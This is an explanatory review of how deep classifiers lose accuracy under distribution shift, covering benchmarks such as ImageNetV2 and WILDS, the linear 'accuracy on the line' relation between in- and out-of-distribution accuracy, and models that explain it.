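# Empirical regularities in out-of-distribution generalization of deep networks

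## Distribution shift and how it is measured

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data people later use it on. A deep network, a model with many layers of adjustable numerical weights, may label medical scans very accurately in its developers' tests but make many more mistakes on scans from another hospital. Out-of-distribution generalization is the ability to stay accurate through such a change. Researchers have measured it systematically since about 2018, mostly on image classifiers (programs that give each picture one label from a fixed list), and much of the founding evidence dates from 2022 or earlier. Networks usually lose accuracy after a shift, and across many networks the accuracy after the shift can be predicted closely from the accuracy before it, though an ordinary test gives no reason to expect either pattern.

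### What a held-out test certifies

Developers commonly split their data at random, train a model on one part and count its mistakes on the rest. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes this split as the simple trick that machine learning depends on, and adds that benchmark results transfer badly to the real world for many reasons.

The trick has solid mathematics behind it. Let P be a probability distribution over pairs of an input x and its correct label y. The true error of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels a pair from P. Nobody can observe that number, but anyone with n fresh, independent pairs from P can compute the measured error, the fraction of them that the classifier gets wrong. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how often the two differ by t or more:

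Probability(|measured error − true error| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving gives t = √(ln(2/0.05)/2n). With 10,000 test examples, t is 0.0136. So if a classifier scores 90% on such a test, its true accuracy lies between about 88.6% and 91.4%, at 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. The bound is a little loose because it holds for every distribution and every classifier. The usual normal approximation gives a margin of about one point at this size, as the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning calculates in its chapter *Generalization in Classification*.

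The argument requires two conditions, one of which is that the classifier does not depend on the test examples. If researchers fix 200 classifiers in advance and want all 200 margins to hold at once, the 2 in the formula becomes 400 and the margin grows to about 2.1 points, which is tolerable. If they look at each score before designing the next classifier, the formula no longer applies, and scores may rise without any real improvement. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting.

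The other condition is that the test examples and the future examples come from the same distribution P. Suppose a classifier has a true error of 5% on P, and let Q be the distribution containing only the cases it gets wrong. Its accuracy on Q is zero, and no test on data from P, however large, would reveal this. Real data never look like Q, but the example shows that a conclusion about another distribution needs some assumption connecting it to P. Theoretical bounds for shifted data include such an assumption, usually as a term for the distance between the distributions.

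### Domains and kinds of shift

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the training data for the task, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. Both terms are relative to a training set, so the same photograph can be ID for one network and OOD for another.

Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). It adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss, a numerical penalty for each wrong or unsure prediction, on the pooled training data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) gives the quantity to be minimized as (1/n)·Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f is the predictor and ℓ is the loss. The sum has no term for where an example came from.

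Often, though, the origin of the data is recorded. A domain, or environment, is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one camera. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) writes the training distribution as a mixture Σ q(d)·P(d), where P(d) is the distribution of domain d and q(d) is its share of the data. The test distribution has the same form but different shares.

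In a subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, and only the domains' proportions differ. One example from Koh and colleagues is detecting toxic language in online comments, where the domains are demographic groups. A hypothetical classifier that is right on 95% of comments from a group that supplies 90% of the data, and on 60% of comments from the other group, has an average accuracy of 91.5%. If the two groups become equally common, the average falls to 77.5%, although the classifier has not changed. For this reason, Koh and colleagues typically report accuracy on the worst domain for subpopulation shifts.

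An unseen domain is one with no examples in the training data. For instance, given tissue slides from five hospitals, researchers train a tumour detector on slides from some of the hospitals and test it on slides from another. Domain generalization is the attempt to perform well on an unseen domain by training on several others. It differs from domain adaptation, in which the developer already has unlabelled examples from the new domain.

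Another way of sorting shifts looks at which part of the probability distribution changes:

- **Covariate shift:** the inputs change while the relation between input and label stays the same. A classifier that learned from cartoons of dogs and horses may have to label photographs of them, and a dog is still a dog.
- **Label shift:** the labels become more or less common, while the inputs that go with each label look as before. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends this assumption for diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms. During an influenza epidemic more patients have influenza, but influenza looks the same.
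- **Concept shift:** the relation between input and label itself changes. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, give an example from the preprint server arXiv, where the task is to guess a paper's subject category from its title. The phrase "neural network attack" once pointed to computer security and gradually came to point to machine learning.

Concept shift is the hardest of these for ERM because a rule that was correct for the old data is now wrong, and training on more old data would only reinforce it.

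Distribution shifts can be classified by what changes in the world, such as time, environment or group, or by which probabilities change. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania treat these classifications as largely separate. One change of environment can involve several probabilistic kinds of shift at once. For example, a new hospital may stain its slides differently, see more advanced cases and use a different threshold between benign and malignant. Researchers who have only the slides and labels usually cannot tell how much of each kind of shift is present.

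### Natural, synthetic and adversarial shifts

A natural distribution shift comes from differences in how, where or when people collected the data, while a synthetic shift comes from editing existing examples. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction. Its natural shifts use unmodified images, and its synthetic ones include added noise, blur, simulated fog and snow, and pictures redrawn in another artistic style. Synthetic shifts are convenient because an experimenter can set their exact type and strength, but success on them may not carry over to natural shifts, so this has to be tested.

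Adversarial examples are a special case of edited images. An attacker searches for a tiny change to the pixels, within a fixed limit, that pushes a particular network towards a wrong answer. In one of the settings that Taori and colleagues use, no colour value may change by more than 2/255 of its range, which is hard to see. Because the search uses the network under attack, each network is effectively tested on a different set of images, made as difficult for it as possible, whereas a shift such as moving a camera to a different forest does not depend on the network.

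Some test sets don't fit neatly into one of these categories. ImageNet-A contains only unedited photographs that one standard network, a ResNet-50, misclassified, so its images are natural but adversarially selected. Accuracy on ImageNet-A follows a different pattern for networks weaker than that ResNet-50 than for stronger ones.

### The test beds

The mildest natural shifts come from repeating the process used to collect an old test set. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, such as airplane and frog, selected from a much larger collection called Tiny Images. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set, CIFAR-10.1. They traced the original images back to their search keywords, picked about 2,000 unused images with the same mix of keywords, and followed the original labelling instructions. They removed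 near-duplicates and ran no classifier on the images until the set was finished.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did the same for ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. They took photographs from a similar period on Flickr, the original source, and hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, as the makers of ImageNet had done. The result, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images, ten per class. Both studies aimed to keep the shift as small as possible.

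Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed software to test domain generalization. Its first version contains seven image datasets, each with several domains, such as handwritten digits at different angles, objects in different visual styles, or wildlife photographs from different places. The experimenter holds out one domain, trains on the others, tests on the held-out one, and repeats this for each domain. In most of the datasets, only the look of the images changes between domains, but in Colored MNIST, a set of artificially coloured digits, the relation between image and label also changes.

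WILDS collects ten datasets from applications, covering images, text, molecules and program code. Its domains include 323 wildlife cameras and 8,421 code repositories. Some of its datasets mix two kinds of shift. In the satellite dataset, the test images come from later years than the training images, so the years are unseen domains, but the world regions are the same and performance is measured by accuracy on the worst region. Koh and colleagues deliberately kept datasets on which accuracy fell substantially and left out candidates on which it did not, including a set of driving scenes from different locations, so WILDS is a poor guide to how often a change of domain lowers accuracy. The same is true of Wild-Time, a benchmark by Yao and colleagues that splits data by date. One of its tasks uses American high-school yearbook portraits from before 1970 for training and later ones for testing.

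### Two scores for one model

The basic measurement is the same on all of these. A researcher trains a network, freezes its weights, and runs it on an ID test set and an OOD test set. The rest of the literature builds on plots with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis, where each network is a single point. In the study by Recht and colleagues, ResNet-152, a widely used image network, got 78.3% on the original ImageNet test images and 67.0% on ImageNetV2. This puts it 11.3 percentage points below the diagonal, where ID and OOD accuracy are equal.

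When researchers recreate a test set, they take the ID score from the original. When data are divided by domain or year, they hold out some examples from the training domains or years. Wild-Time, for example, holds out 10% of the examples from each training period for most tasks. The ID and OOD scores must also cover the same classes. ObjectNet, a test set of household objects, shares 113 classes with ImageNet, so Taori and colleagues compute the ImageNet score on only those classes.

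Each point also has a margin of error in both directions, about one percentage point for 10,000 images and somewhat more for 2,000. This is small enough to compare networks of clearly different quality, but not to rank networks of similar quality. Taori and colleagues placed 204 networks on such plots, and the near-linear trend becomes visible only with many points.

### Whether the new data are harder

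The most obvious explanation for a point below the diagonal is that the new images are harder. Recht and colleagues also considered chance and overuse of the old test set. Chance variation is far too small to explain the drop, since the 95% margin of error with 10,000 images is at most one percentage point. To check the old scores, they reshuffled CIFAR-10 at random into new training and test sets and retrained three networks. One, a VGG network, scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the reshuffled splits, against 93.6% on the original test set and 84.9% on the newly collected one. The drop did not appear on the reshuffled splits because reshuffling keeps the distribution fixed. The result also counts against overuse as the main cause, because the network did just as well on images outside the original test set.

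The remaining explanation is a difference between the distributions. The paper that introduced the new test set suggested that its images are slightly "harder". *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) compared people with networks on both test sets. Five people trained on the 1,000 classes, using only original ImageNet pictures, and then labeled 1,000 images from each test set in mixed order. Any label that correctly described something in the image counted. Each person's accuracy on the new set was between 0.9 points lower and 0.5 points higher than on the old set, while three networks lost between 5.3 and 8.4 points. The five people were the paper's authors, and three of them had seen the test images during an earlier annotation round, at least six months before. With 1,000 images per set, a human drop of a point or two could also go unnoticed.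 Even so, the contrast with the networks is large, and it means that a classifier can label the new images without losing five points or more.

Still, the new images seem to be harder to recognize. Recht and colleagues had matched them to the old ones by selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who pick an image when asked which pictures in a grid show a given object. They estimated it from about ten workers per image. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, noticed that matching on these estimates introduces a bias even if the estimates are right on average. Raw Flickr results contain many poor pictures, so when one of them gets a high score from ten workers, the score is probably inflated by chance. An ImageNet picture with the same score has already passed an earlier selection, so its true selection frequency is probably at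 least that high.

In Engstrom and colleagues' simplified model, the replicated dataset is a blend of the intended distribution and the unfiltered Flickr one, with weight n/(n + α + β) on the intended part. Here n is the number of workers per image, and α and β describe the spread of quality on Flickr. With ten workers and α = β = 2, the values they use for illustration, 29% of the blend is unfiltered. The real data showed the same tendency. With forty new workers per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. Their correction for this left about 3.6 ± 1.5 of the original 11.7 points of lost accuracy unexplained.

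The two findings are compatible. Selection frequency reflects how readily paid workers recognize an object while scanning a grid of 48 pictures, whereas the five labellers had studied the classes for weeks. Networks lose accuracy on less typical pictures that a careful person still gets right. The size of the loss that remains on equally typical pictures is less certain. The estimate of 3.6 points depends on a statistical model of the workers, and a simpler correction left 4.6. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that differences between individual workers, which they did not model, would explain some of the remaining loss.

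## The linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy

Networks lost accuracy on the repeated test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but their ranking hardly changed. In their 2019 study, Recht and colleagues measured drops of 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. ResNet-152 came 21st on both the old and the new ImageNet images, and AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, came 64th on both. The network that had been first came third, with practically the same score as the new leader. Most of the 30 CIFAR-10 classifiers in the 2018 study by Recht and colleagues moved by three places or fewer.

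The new scores also followed a simple formula. In percentage points, the 2019 study found:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

For example, a ResNet with 110 layers scored 93.5% on the old CIFAR-10 images. The formula gives 85.3% for the new ones, and the measured score was 85.2%.

### Why this counted against overfitting

Researchers had compared models on the same test images for almost a decade, and they commonly tuned new models by their scores on those images. If this had caused serious adaptive overfitting, it should have affected the newest models most, because they followed the longest period of tuning. Part of their lead over older models would have disappeared on new test images, and the slope of the line would have been below 1.

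Both slopes were above 1, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet. In the 2018 study, the best network led a standard ResNet by about 4 points on the old CIFAR-10 images and by about 8 on the new ones. Even some very small gains carried over to the new images. Cutout, which blanks out random patches of the training images, had raised one network's accuracy by only 0.12 points on the old images, but it raised it by about 1.5 points on the new ones. With 2,000 test images, the 1.5-point gain is not far above the margin of error.

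A slope above 1 doesn't rule out every kind of overfitting. As Recht and colleagues point out, tuning might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would lower the whole line without flattening it. For CIFAR-10 this seems unlikely, since a VGG network did as well on reshuffled splits of the data as on the original test set.

It is less clear why so much reuse of the test set did so little harm. Researchers may mostly act on clear improvements, so little information about individual test images leaks into their designs. Or the models people build with standard methods may be too similar to one another to overfit to the quirks of a particular test set. The experiments offer little evidence for one explanation over the other.

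The size of the drop depended heavily on the choice of images. ImageNetV2 matches the old images in estimated selection frequency, and average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on it than on the original test set. Recht and colleagues built two other test sets from the same pool of candidates. Average accuracy fell by 3.2 points on a set of images that at least 70% of the workers had selected, and it rose by 2.1 points on a set of the ten most often selected images in each class. On all three sets, the models still lay close to a straight line. Doubts about the size of the drop, such as those that Engstrom and colleagues raised, therefore do not undermine the linear relation.

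### The probit scale

A straight line in raw accuracy can't hold everywhere, because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%. The CIFAR-10 formula, for example, gives an accuracy of about zero on the new images for a model that scored 43% on the old ones, although random guessing among ten classes would score 10%.

The probit scale removes these limits. It replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that has a share p of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where each further point of accuracy removes a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

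Accuracy on the line is the finding that, across many models, OOD accuracy is close to a linear function of ID accuracy on this scale:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

The slope a and intercept b depend on the pair of datasets and are the same for all models on the line. Recht and colleagues had already found that this form fitted their ImageNet results better than raw accuracy did, across models that scored from 21% to 83% on the original images.

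Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.9 and b is −0.3. A model with 90% ID accuracy is at 1.28 on the probit scale. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 0.3 gives 0.85, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 80%. For a model with 95% ID accuracy, the same calculation converts 1.64 to 1.18, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 88%.

ID accuracy rose by five points and OOD accuracy by almost eight. The slope in raw accuracy is therefore above 1 even though a is below 1, because OOD accuracy has more room to rise before it reaches 100%. The gap narrowed from about ten points to seven. A more accurate model on the same line would show a similar narrowing, so a smaller gap alone does not show that a training method handles the shift better.

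### Three thousand models

Dataset replications are a very mild shift, and the first studies mainly covered one family of networks. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how far the pattern extends. They trained over 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations, many of them on partly trained versions of the same model.

For each pair of datasets, they independently trained many different models on data from the first distribution, measured each model's ID and OOD accuracy, then plotted the two scores on probit axes and fitted a line. The models included modern neural networks and much older methods, such as nearest neighbours, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training images.

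Existing theory gave little reason to expect a linear relation. The usual bounds depend on the distance between the two distributions and allow a model to lie anywhere within a band around the diagonal. Most of the plots instead showed a narrow trend clearly below the diagonal.

| Training data | New data | What changes | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Repeated collection | 1,060 | 0.995 |
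| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | Second repeat, other annotators | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Photos from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Photos from ImageNet | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | Simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | Altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Repeated collection | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects | YCB-Objects, new textures | Backgrounds of rendered scenes | 39 | 0.975 |
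| Satellite images | Later satellite images | Years, and worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained | New cameras | Location | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, from scratch | New cameras | Location | 63 | 0.536 |

R² is the share of the variation in the models' OOD scores that the line accounts for. When R² is 0.995, the typical distance from the line is about 7% (√0.005) of the overall spread of the scores. When it is 0.536, the distance is about 68%. R² also depends on which models are plotted, because the same scatter around the line gives a lower R² when the models are all about equally good than when they range from very weak to very strong.

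The error in percentage points is a more useful figure for someone choosing between good models. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, the OOD accuracy of any model produced by ordinary training (ERM) lies within one percentage point of the line. Their experiments support this conjecture, but they have not proved it.

The high R² values depend only partly on the choice of scale. On ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.2, R² was already 0.98 in raw accuracy and rounded to 1.0 on the probit scale. The logit scale, a similar transformation that uses the logarithm of the odds, worked equally well.

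The satellite result is perhaps the most relevant to practical use. The models classify the use of land or buildings into 62 categories. The training images date from 2002 to 2013, and the OOD images from 2016 to 2018. The OOD score is the accuracy in the model's worst region, usually Africa. The linear relation thus holds when both the years and the mix of regions change. Miller and colleagues left out models with less than 10% accuracy to reduce noise.

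The wildlife task has the weakest linear fit in the table, partly because its scores are noisy. Models identify species in photos from 48 cameras, none of which were among the 243 used for training. They are scored by macro F1, which gives rare and common species equal weight. Many species have ten or fewer test photos, so the scores are uncertain. Networks pretrained on ImageNet also followed a different line from networks trained only on the wildlife photos, although pretraining did not change the line on the satellite task or the CIFAR-10 replications. Some models trained on large web collections, or never trained on the task's own data, also depart from the usual line.

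### Moving along the line

Some design choices might raise OOD accuracy without raising ID accuracy, which would put a model above the line. Miller and colleagues examined this most closely on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, using a weak type of model (a linear classifier on raw pixels), a middling one (a linear classifier on random image features) and a strong one (a ResNet).

They varied the hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training. For the ResNet, these included the depth, from 18 to 101 layers, and the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, from 0.00001 to 10. They also tested the ResNet after each of 350 passes through the training data, and trained all three types on random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 images instead of the full 50,000.

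Many of these changes had a large effect on accuracy, but the models stayed on the original line, with an R² of 0.99 in each experiment. A strong network that is stopped early or trained on only a fraction of the data has about the same OOD accuracy as a weaker type of model with the same ID accuracy. The subsets came from the same distribution as the full training set, so this experiment doesn't show what effect training on different data would have.

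Similar tests on CINIC-10, simulated fog and the satellite images gave the same result, though accuracy in the worst satellite region was somewhat more scattered, with R² still above 0.91. Recht and colleagues had also tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist adversarial examples, and it fell almost exactly on the same line as the others.

If a line like this holds, the model with the highest ID accuracy also has the highest OOD accuracy, to within the scatter. But models don't have to fall on the line, and Miller and colleagues describe an easy way to make one that doesn't. For example, a ten-class model might have 95% ID and 88% OOD accuracy. If half of its answers, chosen at random, are replaced with random guesses, its ID accuracy falls to 52.5% and its OOD accuracy to about 49%. The invented line above gives only about 40% OOD accuracy at that ID accuracy, so the altered model is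 about nine points above the line. Nobody would want to use such a model, and the regularity holds only for models that people actually train. Miller and colleagues say they have no satisfactory way to define that class precisely.

### Exceptions in the same study

Miller and colleagues found no such line for Camelyon17, the tumour-detection dataset in WILDS. The model has to decide whether a small patch of a tissue slide contains tumour tissue. The training patches come from three hospitals and the OOD patches from another, which stains and scans its slides differently. A linear fit between ID and OOD accuracy had an R² of only 0.40. Among models with about 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance on this balanced test set, to 95%, so a developer could not have used ID accuracy to identify which of these models would be useless at the new hospital.

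They looked for the cause in several places:

- **Random variation in training:** averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs left R² at 0.39, so luck in individual runs does not explain the scatter.
- **Length of training:** stopping each run according to its accuracy on held-out patches from the training hospitals, and then averaging over runs, raised R² to 0.77. Stopping according to accuracy on a separate set of OOD patches gave only 0.46.
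- **Pretraining on ImageNet:** this did not help, and R² was 0.05.
- **Artificial colour variation:** randomly changing the colours of the training patches, to imitate differences between hospitals, raised average OOD accuracy considerably and brought R² to 0.77, or 0.95 after averaging over runs. All of these models had fairly high ID accuracy, so it is unclear whether the trend would extend to weaker ones.

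The test data may also be part of the problem. The 85,054 OOD patches come from only ten slides, and patches from the same slide resemble each other. Margins of error calculated as if the patches were independent are therefore far too narrow.

To test the effect of such repetition, Miller and colleagues built artificial test sets of airplanes and cats from many altered copies of a few original pictures. The R² of the linear fit rose from 0.66 to 0.94 as the number of originals grew. Repetition in the training set weakened the fit much less. The small number of slides in Camelyon17 is therefore a plausible contributor to its scatter, but the experiment used different images and cannot show how much of the scatter it explains.

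Some synthetic shifts also break the trend. CIFAR-10-C applies 19 kinds of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images. Fog gave an almost perfect linear fit, but one test with random pixel noise gave an R² of only 0.44. A comparison of noise types and a theorem about normally distributed data suggest that the structure of the noise affects the fit. Miller and colleagues do not explain why many corruptions gave a closer linear fit for ImageNet models than for CIFAR-10 models.

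A weak correlation can also mean that the ID test was too easy, even if the OOD test was sound. An earlier version of the wildlife dataset randomly split photos from the training cameras between the training set and the ID test set. These cameras take pictures in bursts, so some test photos were near-copies of training photos. Pretrained networks had similarly high ID scores but widely varying OOD scores, so the plotted points formed an almost vertical line. Splitting the photos by date made the relation much clearer.

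More recent work questions what can be inferred from a close linear fit. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that pooling dissimilar OOD examples can produce a positive trend. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that benchmarks with such a trend lack the shifts that would make misleading features harmful.

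### Text and tabular data

The evidence outside image classification is thinner and uses a mix of measures. Miller and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar linear trend in question answering, using new test sets for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2022 study of question answering by Anas Awadalla and colleagues found that different types of language model follow the same trend once fine-tuned (trained further) on the task.

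Mayilvahanan and colleagues themselves studied loss rather than accuracy in over 6,000 saved versions of large language models. They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to test questions, such as science or common-sense problems. The points followed a curve called a shifted power law:

test loss ≈ K · (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

Here E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses a model can reach on the two datasets with the given training data, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. Changing the model size or training settings had little or no effect on the curve, and replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, moved the curve only slightly.

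This closely resembles the findings for images, but the relation is different. The study has no matched pairs of ID and OOD test sets, and a predictable loss does not guarantee useful accuracy. On one set of difficult science questions, Mamba's loss followed the curve, but its accuracy never rose above chance.

Some researchers now control for the ID–OOD relation in text. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examines whether language models that improve on one OOD test also improve on another. Since models with better ID performance are likely to do better on both, it first subtracts the part of each OOD score that a regression on the ID score predicts. This step relies on earlier evidence for the relation and does not test it again.

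In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) tested 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks using tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as patient records or loan applications). They found a correlation of 0.81 between ID and OOD accuracy, pooled across all tasks. Every method tends to score high on both test sets if a task is easy and low if it is hard, so the pooled correlation can be high even if ID accuracy poorly predicts which method has the best OOD accuracy on a given task. The result is therefore weaker evidence for a linear relation than Miller and colleagues' separate fit for each pair of datasets.

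The outliers came from the four tasks with the largest label shift, where the proportion of positive cases changes most. One of these tasks is to predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. On it, a well-tuned standard method lost 34 points of accuracy at new schools. ID accuracy and the size of the label shift together accounted for about 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy.

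Tabular foundation models are trained in advance on a large collection of tables and then make predictions for a new table without further training. In the most recent test on tables, *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) compare nine of these models on three TableShift tasks and conclude that the linear relation extends to them. They measure performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

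The support for that conclusion is limited. Each task has at most nine points, and the study reports no measure of fit. On the home-loan task, the two models with the best OOD scores had only moderate ID scores. All ID scores on that task were between 0.70 and 0.74, and even a real trend would be hard to see over such a narrow range.

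## Explanations of the linear relation

An explanation of the linear relation must show why very different classifiers with the same ID accuracy lose nearly the same amount of accuracy on the new data. Researchers have traced this to differences in how hard the examples are, to mistakes that classifiers share, and to the geometry of high-dimensional data. All of these explanations use simplified mathematical models, so how well they apply depends on how closely real classifiers and datasets resemble those models.

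### Easy and hard examples

Recht and colleagues (2018) suggested that the old and new test sets might contain the same two groups of images, one easy and one hard, in different proportions. In this model, a classifier that mislabels a fraction e of the easy images mislabels a fraction κ·e of the hard ones, where κ is the same for every classifier.

If h is the share of hard images in the old test set and h′ their share in the new one, the overall error rates are:

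old error = (1 − h)·e + h·κ·e = (1 + (κ − 1)·h)·e

new error = (1 + (κ − 1)·h′)·e

Dividing the second line by the first removes e. The new error is therefore c times the old error, where c = (1 + (κ − 1)·h′)/(1 + (κ − 1)·h) is the same for every classifier. In terms of accuracy, this is a straight line:

new accuracy = c · old accuracy − (c − 1)

Suppose κ is 6 and the share of hard images rises from 10% to 30%. Then c is 2.5/1.5, or about 1.67.

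| Classifier | Easy images | Hard images | Old test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 88% | 97% | 95% |
| B | 96% | 76% | 94% | 90% |
| C | 92% | 52% | 88% | 80% |

From C to B, accuracy rises by 6 points on the old test set and 10 on the new one. From B to A, it rises by 3 and 5, so the slope is about 1.67 in both cases. Recht and colleagues measured a slope of 1.62 on CIFAR-10 in 2018, so a larger share of hard images could produce a slope of about that size.

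Other details fit the model less well. If κ is fixed, every classifier's error rate should grow by the same factor, but on the real CIFAR-10 images AlexNet's grew by a factor of 1.7 and that of DARC, a much more accurate network, grew by a factor of 3. For ImageNet, a slope of 1.11 should come with an intercept of −11 points, but the measured intercept was −20.2. A looser version of the model, in which accuracy on hard images can be any linear function of accuracy on easy ones, still gives a straight line and can match these intercepts. But that line is straight in raw accuracy, while real results are usually closer to a straight line on the probit scale.

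Recht and colleagues addressed the scale in 2019 by replacing the two groups with a continuous range of difficulty. Each image has a difficulty τ, and in a given test set τ follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. Each classifier has a skill s and labels an image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). That is the probability that a random number z from the standard normal distribution is below s − τ, or equivalently that z + τ is below s. The sum z + τ is itself normally distributed, with mean m and variance v + 1, which gives:

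Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (s − m)/√(v + 1)

On the probit scale, accuracy on either test set is thus a linear function of skill, so the two accuracies are linearly related. The slope is √(v₁ + 1)/√(v₂ + 1) and the intercept is (m₁ − m₂)/√(v₂ + 1), where subscript 1 refers to the old test set and subscript 2 to the new one. The line is lower when the new images are harder on average, and flatter when their difficulty varies more. If both variances are 1 and the mean difficulty rises by 0.5, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to about 82%, and one with 95% falls to about 90%.

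Recht and colleagues presented both versions as illustrations, not as the true cause. Miller and colleagues object that it is unclear what "hard" means for a test set such as CIFAR-10.1. Both versions also assume that a single number determines how well a classifier does on every kind of image.

This assumption can fail when the data contain a spurious correlation, a relation between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but fails or reverses elsewhere. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) compares classifiers' accuracies on different subpopulations of the same data. On the probit scale, the relation between these accuracies was linear in datasets without spurious correlations but stayed curved in datasets with them. If accuracy on one subpopulation is a curved function of accuracy on the other, mixing the subpopulations in new proportions also produces a curve in raw accuracy.

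### Shared mistakes

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) starts from the observation that image classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same images. For pairs of ImageNet classifiers, the probability that both are right or both are wrong is about 25 percentage points higher than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

Mania and Sra define the dominance probability of a pair of classifiers as the probability that the less accurate one gets an image right and the more accurate one gets it wrong. They call a set of classifiers ordered if this probability is zero for every pair, which means each classifier gets right every image that a less accurate one gets right.

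Their other condition limits the shift. Three classifiers can produce eight patterns of right and wrong answers on an image. The patterns "all right" and "all wrong" don't matter here, because a change in how often they occur moves all three OOD accuracies by the same amount. For each of the other six patterns, let P(A) be its probability in the old data and Q(A) its probability in the new data. Mania and Sra require that:

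(1 − δ₁)·P(A) − ν₁ ≤ Q(A) ≤ (1 + δ₂)·P(A) + ν₂

The two δ values limit proportional changes, and the two ν values allow small absolute changes on top.

Proposition 1 combines the conditions. Take three ordered classifiers with ID accuracies a₁ ≤ a₂ ≤ a₃, plot ID against OOD accuracy, and draw a line through the weakest and the strongest. The vertical distance r between the middle classifier and this line is then limited:

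r ≤ (δ₁ + δ₂)·(a₃ − a₂)·(a₂ − a₁)/(a₃ − a₁) + max(ν₁, ν₂) + (1 + max(a₃ − a₂, a₂ − a₁)/(a₃ − a₁))·ν₂

In words, the middle classifier has to be close to the line unless the shift greatly changes how often the patterns occur.

If three classifiers with accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 are ordered, all three get the same 60% of images right. The two better ones also get a further 10% right, and the best one alone gets another 10% right. Each of these 10% groups can change size on the new data. Mania and Sra found that δ₁ = 0.31 and δ₂ = 0.38, with ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008, cover the change from ImageNet to ImageNetV2. If the ν terms are ignored, a 10% group can shrink to 6.9% or grow to 13.8%.

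In the worst case, one layer shrinks as far as possible and the other grows as far as possible. The best classifier is then 20.7 points above the weakest. The line puts the middle classifier halfway, 10.35 points above the weakest, but it is actually 6.9 or 13.8 points above. The deviation is 3.45 points, and the ν terms raise the limit to about 5.5 points, or 0.055.

If the same three classifiers made independent mistakes, the weakest would be right and the middle one wrong on 18% of images, and the reverse would hold on 28%. Mania and Sra construct a shift within the same limits that raises the 18% to 25.7% and cuts the 28% to 18.4%. The OOD accuracies of the weakest, middle and strongest classifiers become 0.646, 0.573 and 0.826, so the middle one is now the worst, and it lies 0.163 below the line.

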